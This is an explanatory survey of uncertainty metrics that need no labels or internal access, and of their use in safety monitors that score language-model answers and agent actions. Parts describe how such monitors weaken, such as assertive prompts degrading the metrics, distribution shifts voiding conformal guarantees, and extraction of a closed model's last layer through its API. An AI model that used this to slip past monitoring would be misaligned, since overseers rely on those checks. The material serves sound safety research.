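# Uncertainty metrics that work on open and closed language models without task labels or training data, and their use in AI safety monitoring

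## What is an uncertainty metric, and how is it tested?

An uncertainty metric assigns each of a language model's answers a score that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers often cannot tell them apart from the text alone. With a reliable score, a system could hold back a doubtful answer, check it against an outside source or pass the question to a human expert (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*).

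### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers usually add up the logarithms of the token probabilities (logprobs) instead.

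The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. Sampling software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding. Wang and Zhang drew five answers per question at temperature 1.0 when they wanted variety, and used 0.1 when they wanted a single, almost repeatable answer. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which restricts the draw to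 the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold.

When a language model samples its output, it can give different answers to the same question. How much the answers vary depends partly on how the model distributes probability over possible next tokens. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a peaked distribution, with most of the probability on a few tokens, from a flat one that spreads it over many. A single different token early on can also change the rest of the answer, since every later token depends on it.

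However, variation in wording is a poor guide to variation in meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but share almost no characters. The paper also tests a small open model on two illustrative questions. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the sampled answers all took the same side. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agreed with one another but were wrong. The first case is why some metrics, such as semantic entropy, group answers by meaning before measuring how much they differ. The second is harder to deal with, because comparing the answers with each other could not have exposed the error.

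### Uncertainty and confidence

A confidence score gives the same information as an uncertainty score in reverse, so a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, subtracting it from 1 gives confidence. If it has no upper limit, reversing its sign keeps the answers in the same order from most to least certain, but the result does not look like a probability.

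Papers do not use "uncertainty" and "confidence" consistently. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note that some authors use the two words interchangeably. Their own definition of uncertainty is the instability of a model's confidence over many trials. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct. Both definitions of uncertainty describe spread, which is different from error, so experiments are needed to test whether a given measure of spread predicts errors.

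Metrics also differ in what they score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes metrics that score a question together with a particular answer from metrics that score the question alone. A score for the question alone indicates how reliable the model is on that question, but it is the same whichever answer the model gives.

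### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and further training can't remove it. The standard example, used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the toss of a fair coin, which no amount of extra data can help anyone predict with better than 50% accuracy. In language, aleatoric uncertainty mostly takes the form of ambiguity. For example, "dyslexia" and "anagram" are both proper answers to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", a question that *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes from a collection of ambiguous questions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, as when it is asked about an event that took place after its training.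 New training data or a retrieved news report would reduce this uncertainty.

The distinction has an exact form in Bayesian statistics, which treats a model's weights as uncertain quantities. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then splits into two parts:

total entropy of the answer = average entropy of the answer with the weights fixed + mutual information between the answer and the weights

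The first part is aleatoric, since it would remain even if the right weights were known. The second is epistemic, since it is large when different plausible versions of the model would give different answers. Computing it requires a distribution over the weights, which for a large language model is far too big to work out and often inaccessible. The boundary between the two parts also depends on the set-up. If a user adds "I mean the word game", a question whose ambiguity was irreducible now has one answer. Abbasli and colleagues treat the division as approximate, because ambiguity, random sampling and missing knowledge all affect the same observed signal.

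That mixing makes errors harder to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six metrics on five models and found that the scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers, 256 (the total) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). An error predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer, while one that also used the question's estimated ambiguity gave a chance near zero. For the number of lines in a sonnet, where 14 is the only valid answer, the second predictor gave 1.2%.

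### Ranking and calibration

To test a metric, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, mark each reply as right or wrong, and compare the marks with the metric's scores. A metric ranks answers well if correct ones tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if its confidence values match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

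The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, if three correct answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

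The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A score of zero is perfect. With two bins divided at 0.5, the upper bin of the example holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average confidence is 0.80 and two of the three answers are correct, a gap of 0.13. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3, with an average of 0.35 and one of the two answers correct, a gap of 0.15. The weighted average is 0.14. The result depends on the bins, and a single bin for all five answers would give 0.02. Wang and Zhang use ten bins, as does *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

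The Brier score is computed without bins. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that number and the confidence. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. In the example, the wrong answer at 0.7 confidence contributes 0.49, about half of the total of 0.99, and the average over the five answers is 0.20.

If every score is halved, the correct answers have scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20, and the wrong ones have 0.35 and 0.15. The AUROC stays the same because the answers are still ranked in the same order. But the average confidence is now 0.31 while 60% of the answers are still correct, and both of the other measures get worse. Conversely, giving every answer a score of 0.6 matches the success rate exactly but does nothing to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

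| Measure | Original scores | Every score halved | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The useless constant gets a better Brier score than the halved scores, even though the halved scores still rank the answers well. Tao and colleagues tested 80 real models on a hard multiple-choice exam and also found that good calibration did not guarantee good ranking, and that accurate models such as GPT-4.1 could be poorly calibrated.

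Poor calibration is less serious than poor ranking because it can be corrected afterwards. Kang and colleagues describe several methods that fit a curve from raw scores to observed success rates. A steadily rising curve cannot reverse the order of two answers, however, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. The better methods also need answers that someone has already graded. Ranking is therefore the fairer test for a metric that has to work without such labels. An entropy that can take any positive value cannot be tested for calibration until someone maps it onto the range from 0 to 1.

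### Selective answering

Ranking is most directly useful in selective answering, where a system withholds the answers it is least certain about. In the example, a system that gives all five answers is right 60% of the time. Withholding the wrong answer at 0.3 raises its accuracy to 75% (three of four). Withholding the correct answer at 0.4 as well lowers it to 67% (two of three). If the system also withholds the wrong answer at 0.7, both remaining answers are correct, but it leaves three of the five questions unanswered.

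A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered. The prediction rejection ratio summarizes a similar curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers withheld, as a single number. The ratio is 0 when answers are withheld at random, 1 when all wrong answers are withheld before any correct ones, and negative when correct answers tend to be withheld first.

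Staliūnaitė and colleagues used this ratio to measure how much ambiguity weakens error prediction. For Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open model, an error predictor based on semantic entropy scored 0.42 on the collection of ambiguous questions, and 0.51 when it was also given an estimate of each question's ambiguity. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions of which about 16% are ambiguous, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.76. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results. The correction also requires training a classifier on questions labelled for ambiguity, and theirs performed only modestly, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

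### Errors in the marking

All of these measures depend on correct marks, and free text is hard to mark. Comparing strings takes little compute, but it fails "10 cents" when the answer key has "$0.10". The common alternative is to have a second language model judge whether the answer and the key agree. The choice of marking method can change the results considerably. Staliūnaitė and colleagues marked the same Qwen3-14B answers to the ambiguous questions in two ways. A judge model passed 53% of them, while a stricter automatic score of factual agreement averaged 0.33. The judge accepted "2001" where the key had "2001 fiscal year", but the stricter method did not.

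Sources differ on how much harm random marking mistakes do. According to a derivation in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), they lower the measured AUROC of any score that is better than chance. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) treats mistakes unrelated to the score as noise without bias. The disagreement matters little for comparing metrics. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, they shrink the gap between each metric's AUROC and 0.5 by the same proportion, so the metrics keep the same order in a large enough test.

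Marking mistakes that correlate with the uncertainty score are more dangerous, and answer length can cause them. Adding up log probabilities makes long answers look uncertain, because every extra token lowers the total. If the marking method also tends to fail long answers, the metric appears to catch errors that don't exist. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* also reports a human check of 450 answers, which traced part of the bias to length and found that judge models agreed best with people. A small lead for one metric over another therefore means little unless we know who or what marked the answers.

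### Levels of access

Metrics also differ in how much access to the model they require. A black-box metric uses only the model's output text. A grey-box metric also uses token probabilities, which some providers return along with the text. A white-box metric uses the model's weights or its hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each layer and token. Kang and colleagues use the three terms this way, but definitions vary between papers. Ou and colleagues have only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box, while Tao and colleagues include a score based on token probabilities among their black-box methods. A metric described as black-box may therefore require token probabilities.

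## What does it mean to need no task and no data, and why do safety monitors want that?

A safety monitor checks what a deployed model writes or does and intervenes when something looks wrong. An uncertainty metric can supply one of its signals. But the monitor's operator often doesn't know the tasks in advance, has few labelled failures and cannot see inside the model, so the metric should work without task labels, training data or access to the model's internals.

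### Three conditions and the needs behind them

A metric is task-agnostic if its definition is the same for every kind of task, with no part designed or tuned for one of them. The average log probability of an answer's tokens is task-agnostic because software computes it the same way for a poem, a proof or a database command. Running several sampled programs and counting how often their outputs agree works only for code, so that metric is task-specific. Safety monitors need task-agnostic metrics because users make requests that nobody foresaw. A single conversation can move from a tax question to a shell script, and a metric built for one of them gives no meaningful score for the other.

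A metric is data-independent if it needs no labelled examples and no training to produce its score. Labels are verdicts on past outputs, such as "correct" or "wrong" for an answer and "safe" or "harmful" for an action. The condition excludes probes, which learn from a model's hidden states, and external calibrators, which are separate models trained to predict correctness, but it leaves many metrics. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compared 19, of which only two learned from labelled questions and answers. The similar term "data-agnostic" can mislead. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) uses it for inputs that do not depend on the task, but combines them with hidden states to train an estimator, which still requires labelled data.

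Metrics that need no training data are useful for safety monitoring because labelled failures are scarce. If 1% of a system's actions are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random will find about ten. The reviewer may need to be an expert, and a new kind of task requires new labels. Even experts cannot judge some failures confidently. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far are not enough on their own. Labels also go out of date, since one model's errors may not predict its successor's. A probe fitted to one model's hidden states cannot simply be applied to another's.

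Third, the metric must run on both open and closed models. A hospital might run an open model on its own servers for patient records and send other work to a closed one. An outside evaluator might compare models from several companies. Bakman and colleagues ran all 19 metrics on Llama-3-8B, an open model, but could run only 16 on the closed GPT-4o-mini, because the other three read hidden states or attention patterns. Tao and colleagues could cover closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open ones with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters because several of their metrics need only text. These metrics use disagreement between repeated answers, a confidence number the model states, or hedging words such as "probably".

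Raw scores from the same metric may not be comparable between two models, however. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, spreads its probability so widely that it has high uncertainty scores even on questions it answers correctly. A model with a higher average score is therefore not necessarily less reliable. Evaluators can instead compare how well the metric separates right from wrong answers within each model.

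### What a monitor does with the score

A monitor can withhold a doubtful answer, check it, or have the model ask the user what an unclear request meant. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) lists research on checks, clarifying questions, requests for human help, and deferral to a stronger model. Deferral saves money if a cheap model can handle most requests and only the doubtful ones go to an expensive one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) studies semantic entropy and token probabilities as signals for deciding which requests to defer.

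The stakes are higher for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they can make costly bookings, modify databases or issue irreversible commands. To prevent such harm, a monitor has to score an action before the agent takes it, so that it can pause the agent and ask for a second check or call a human. It also has to score early steps, because if an agent misreads a date in its second step, every later step may look certain and still follow the wrong plan. A review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), describes how uncertainty from early steps can build up over later ones, and notes that most existing research still deals with single questions and answers.

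Correctly predicting a failure does not ensure that the response to it will work. A stronger model that is passed the task may make the same mistake as the weaker one, and a human may know no more than the agent did. *From Uncertainty to Action* makes this point about interventions in general. For many of the methods it reviews, the only reported result is how much the whole system improves, which combines the quality of the uncertainty signal with the quality of the response.

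### False alarms when failures are rare

The share of alarms that are real limits how drastic the response to an alarm can be. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad. If a monitor flags 80% of the bad actions and 10% of the others, only 80 of its 1,070 alarms are real.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
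| All actions | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are real. The flag is still informative, because an alarm raises the chance of a bad action from 1% to about 7%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.2%. But a human who spends five minutes on each alarm would need 89 hours to find those 80 bad actions, and would still miss 20 others. An automatic second check is practical at this alarm rate, but stopping the agent for a human each time probably is not.

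The AUROC does not reveal this problem, because the flag, used as a yes-or-no score, has an AUROC of 0.85 whether 1% or 50% of actions are bad. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were bad, the same flag would give 8 real alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. Reducing misfires helps more than catching a few extra failures. With 100 bad actions and a misfire rate of 1%, the flag would give 99 false alarms, and about 45% of all alarms would be real.

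A second flag with the original rates, applied only to the 1,070 alarms, would leave 64 real alarms and 99 false ones, so 39% would be real. This assumes the two flags make mistakes independently. Two uncertainty metrics computed on the same model are likely to be wrong about the same actions, so the actual gain would be smaller.

### What "data-free" metrics still depend on

Metrics that need no labels or training of their own can still depend on another model. Semantic entropy, for example, must group sampled answers that have the same meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* does this with an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if the estimated probability exceeds 0.5 in both directions. The entailment model was trained on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs labelled by people, so semantic entropy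 relies on labels collected for a different task even though it needs none for the monitor's own tasks.

Mistakes by the entailment model directly affect the score. If ten sampled answers all name the same president, five as "JFK" and five as "John F. Kennedy", the correct entropy is zero. But if the entailment model fails to match the two names, it creates two groups of five and the entropy rises to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Abbasli and colleagues found this kind of inflation particularly on short quiz answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with human ones and found pairwise agreement of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, depending partly on whether an entailment model or a general language model did the grouping.

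*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment model with another auxiliary model, an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then groups answers by the distance between their vectors. Using an embedding model can also make the metric depend on the task. For example, *Look Before You Leap* (2023) measured distance with the same formula for ordinary language and programs but used a different embedding model for each, so someone first had to identify the kind of task. A monitor that receives mixed requests would need to do this automatically.

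The wording of the prompt can also affect how well these metrics work. Bakman and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to be confident and avoid hesitation, and used an automated search to find a similar instruction for GPT-4o-mini. Several metrics then predicted errors less well. On GPT-4o-mini, the drop was largest for metrics based on token probabilities and smaller for those that compare repeated answers. An operator who gives a chatbot a more assertive tone could therefore weaken its monitor. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most metrics.

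Metrics based on repeated answers also depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature near zero the answers are almost identical, and *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which proposes several such metrics, states that they should not be expected to work there. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found that the temperature strongly affects the quality of the estimates, and that the conventional search for a good value takes a lot of computation. The usual alternative is a fixed default. But Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, report that fixed temperatures give confidence scores that are poorly calibrated and bad at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tuning a single temperature improved both calibration and separation. Such tuning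 normally requires questions with known answers, so the metric loses some of its independence from data.

Researchers choose different settings, so results reported under the same name may come from different metrics. Abbasli and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten answers at temperature 1.0, while *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used five at 0.7. The best settings can also depend on the dataset. ReDeEP, a detector that needs no supervised training, performs best with settings chosen for each dataset, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). The paper recommends tuning even unsupervised methods on one dataset and testing them on another.

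### Choosing a threshold

A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Even if the metric needs no labels, the operator needs labelled examples to find a threshold that achieves a particular result, such as catching 80% of wrong answers.

Bakman and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over to new data. They used 500 labelled questions to choose thresholds for every target catch rate from 0 to 100%, then applied them to 1,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. They measured the error as the average gap between the target and actual catch rates. The 500 questions came from TriviaQA itself, from another question-answering collection (NaturalQA), or from a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

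| Metric | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | NaturalQA | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | NaturalQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
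| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

P(True) prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true, and INSIDE compares hidden states across several answers. With thresholds set on the mathematics problems, both missed the intended catch rate on Llama-3-8B by more than 25 percentage points on average. Semantic entropy was much steadier. Only four of the 19 metrics kept this error below 10 percentage points in every setting. Differences of two or three points mean little, since GPT-4o-mini's semantic entropy thresholds appear to work better when they come from a dataset other than the one being tested.

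Some evidence is more favorable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scored each claim in long answers separately and applied thresholds tuned on one of two datasets to the other. The results stayed within 0.028 of those from thresholds tuned on the target dataset. Reusing a threshold from one metric for another worked much worse.

An operator with no labels can still set the alarm rate. Flagging the 2% of actions with the highest scores requires only a record of recent scores, and it keeps the reviewers' workload predictable. But the operator doesn't know what share of the failures the monitor catches. If the operator keeps recomputing the threshold from recent traffic, the alarm rate stays at 2% even when failures suddenly become more common.

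### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score into a statistical guarantee, but it needs labelled data. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to multiple-choice questions, where it gives a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate.

The operator first chooses a tolerated error rate α, such as 10%, and a score for how badly an answer fits a question. One such score is 1 minus the probability the model gives the answer. The operator then computes this score for the correct answer to each of n labelled questions, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores from low to high. The score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, becomes the cut-off. With 99 labelled questions and an α of 10%, this is the 90th score. For a new question, the procedure keeps every answer whose score is at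 or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two. A larger set means more uncertainty, so a monitor could let answers through when the set has one option and send larger sets for review.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the condition that reordering the data leaves their joint probability unchanged. If the 99 labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, the new question's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor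 model produces larger sets.

Questions drawn independently from one fixed population are exchangeable, but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls exchangeability a strong assumption because it excludes many changes over time or between environments. A monitor faces such changes whenever users find new uses for a product or an attacker looks for unusual inputs. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so 90% coverage could mean 99% on easy questions and 81% on an equal number of hard ones.

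Ye and colleagues tested the procedure on nine open models or model families. They prepared 10,000 labelled questions for each of five tasks and used half of them for calibration. Every model they reported averaged above 90% coverage across the tasks, and the lowest coverage on any single task was 89.56%. But the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, so the assumption held by design. They also needed the model's probability for each answer option, which text alone does not provide.

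Salem and colleagues study a related method, conformal risk control, which sets a threshold for withholding answers. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 10% of the answers given were wrong. A few labelled examples cannot establish this, even if every answer is correct. If n labelled answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 11.3% with 25 answers and first falls below 10% with 29. A goal of 1% would require at least 299 answers without an error. In their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, 25 labels from the new dataset were too few to certify any threshold. With 50 labels the system could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

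They also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. The calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without the change. Part of the increase came from using the model's own uncertainty score to define difficulty. When they used another model's score instead, the figure was 31%. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level almost eliminated the problem for Qwen3-4B, but this requires enough labels for each level.

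Changing the prompt was just as harmful. When the researchers kept the old threshold but asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the error rate among its answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold with new labels lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

Thresholds can also keep working after a change that voids the guarantee. *CARE* (2026), which applies conformal methods to medical summaries, took thresholds for detecting omissions set on one dataset and applied them to another. The measured rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The rate had started well below the limit, which left room for the shift. This is reassuring about those datasets, but an operator would have needed to label the new data to know the result.

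### One definition, unequal performance

A task-agnostic metric can still perform better on some tasks than on others. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and measured an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily. Models often repeat a popular misconception with confidence, so their sampled answers agree and the entropy is low.

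*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) examined such differences for eight task-agnostic metrics that need no extra training. Three are entropies computed from repeated answers and their token probabilities, including semantic entropy. Two come from asking the model about its own confidence, and one measures how many words the repeated answers share. The last two vary the input, one by paraphrasing the question and the other by prompting the model repeatedly in a chain. The study tested the metrics on five open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from sets of mathematics problems, quiz questions, commonsense questions and TruthfulQA.

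To find out what each metric responds to, the researchers divided uncertainty into four sources. The model paraphrases a question, clarifies the paraphrase, answers it and then reviews its answer. They repeated this chain many times to estimate each source. They then checked whether these estimates could identify the questions that a model got right less than 70% of the time. The table shows the average AUROC over four of the models, with GSM8K in place of the other mathematics problems.

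| Source | Estimate | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Difference in words between question and paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguity | Difference in meaning between paraphrase and clarification | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Missing knowledge or reasoning | Entropy of the reviewed answers | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Slips in generation | Change between first and reviewed answers | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

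The third estimate scored well partly because it measures something close to what it was tested on. A model whose answers vary from attempt to attempt has high entropy, and it also tends to get the question right less than 70% of the time. This probably helps explain why an entropy measure scored 0.96 on TruthfulQA here but 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold*, where the test was whether answers were correct rather than whether a question was unreliable. The estimates for wording and ambiguity performed close to chance. Guo and colleagues suggest that the questions were too short and clear to reveal uncertainty from those sources.

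Next they measured the mutual information between each metric and each source, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The results varied by task. The metric based on chained prompts shared much more information with the estimate of missing knowledge on the mathematics and quiz questions than on other tasks. On mathematics, verbalized confidence shared little information with most of the sources.

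Guo and colleagues used these patterns to recommend metrics for each task, choosing those that respond to the task's main sources of uncertainty. They scored each recommended order, with 1 meaning that the metrics with the highest AUROC came first. Their method averaged 0.966, compared with 0.931 for a random order and 0.831 for the worst order. The best metric therefore depends on the task, but the gain over a random order was small. It could be even smaller on an unfamiliar task, because the researchers built the profiles and tested the recommendations on the same four datasets. They don't report each metric's own AUROC, which would show how much worse a poor choice performs. Most of the eight metrics could run without internal access, but the ambiguity estimate uses the model's last hidden layer, so the full profile is not available for a closed model.

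### Can a detector learn from correct examples alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether labelled errors are necessary in principle. In their mathematical setting, K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements a language model can produce. The detector is not given K, but it has a possibly infinite list of candidate sets that includes K. It receives true statements one at a time, and every member of K eventually appears. It can also check whether any given statement belongs to G. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains at least one statement outside K. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it can never tell that it has reached that point.

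Their first theorem covers detectors given only true statements. Such a detector can succeed exactly when a learner given the same statements could eventually identify K. One direction of the proof is simple, because a learner that has identified K can check each of the model's statements against it. The other direction uses a detector to identify K. The learner discards every candidate set that lacks a statement already given, then gives the detector each remaining candidate as though that candidate were a language model. The detector eventually flags every candidate that is too large, and the first one on the list that passes both tests is then K.

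In 1980, the computer scientist Angluin worked out when such identification is possible. Every candidate set must have a finite "tell-tale", a group of its members that no smaller candidate within that set fully contains. Many simple collections fail this test, such as {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. If the model can produce every positive whole number and the detector has seen the numbers 1 to 50, the true set may end there, in which case the model hallucinates, or it may go on forever, in which case the model does not. An adversary can repeat old numbers until the detector outputs "hallucinates", then supply new ones until it changes its guess, and keep alternating so that the guesses never settle.

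Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a different collection, the multiples of each whole number, and state that no detector exists for it. The example is mistaken because each set's smallest member identifies the set and must eventually appear, so the collection passes Angluin's test. The theorem does not depend on the example.

In their second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, correctly labelled as true or false, and checks whether the model can produce any of the false ones. If the model hallucinates, a false statement that it can produce will eventually arrive, and this works for every countable list of candidates. The researchers see the result as support for training with expert feedback on wrong answers. But the theorem assumes that the labels eventually cover every false statement, and it does not determine how many labels would be enough in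 practice.

Several of the simplifications make the detector's task easier than in reality. The examples contain no mistakes, every statement is clearly true or false, and computing power is unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues therefore argue that their negative result should carry over to real systems. They also leave out prompts, but expect they can extend the results to include them.

Their goal is much stricter than a monitor's, however. Their detector judges the whole model, and a single false statement is enough for the model to count as hallucinating. Every language model in use today has produced false statements, so a detector that labeled every model "hallucinates" would be right about all of them but useless. A monitor needs to identify which answers to distrust. The theorem's detector also has information only about whether the model can produce a statement, while uncertainty metrics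 use how probable the statement is or how often the model repeats it. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a label-free metric that ranks answers well but imperfectly.

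## What can an outsider observe of a closed model?

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities and hidden states and sample from it freely. The user of a closed model sees only what the provider's application programming interface (API) returns. Providers have restricted this access in several ways since 2023, so a metric that worked on one model may not run on its successor.

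### What an interface can expose

The table divides black-box, grey-box and white-box access more finely.

| What the user gets | Metrics it makes possible |
|---|---|
| One answer as text | Verbalized confidence, counts of hedging words, external calibrators that read text |
| Several answers to one question | Agreement between answers, semantic entropy |
| Probability of each token in the answer | Average log probability |
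| Probabilities of the alternative tokens | Entropy of the next token, P(True) as a probability |
| Reasoning text | Scores for separate reasoning steps |
| Hidden states, attention patterns, weights | Probes, INSIDE |

An outsider can compare several answers using only their text, but the sampling settings must allow the answers to differ. A user who can change the temperature can compare one nearly greedy answer with several varied ones, as Wang and Zhang did. If the provider fixes the temperature at 1, the user can get only the varied answers.

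An API may also give only partial access to token probabilities, listing just the few most probable tokens at each step. This is not enough to compute an exact entropy. Suppose the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The remaining 5% could belong to five more tokens at 0.01 each, or it could be spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000. The entropy could therefore be anywhere from 1.26 to 1.76 nats.

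Some metrics need the probability that a model assigns to text it did not write, such as another model's answer. Users could once get this from OpenAI's API, which could return log probabilities for their prompts. OpenAI removed that option in 2023, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

### How token probabilities can reveal part of a model

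Providers have a security reason to restrict token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used the ordinary paid API to extract the last layer of two closed OpenAI models and find the hidden state size of three others.

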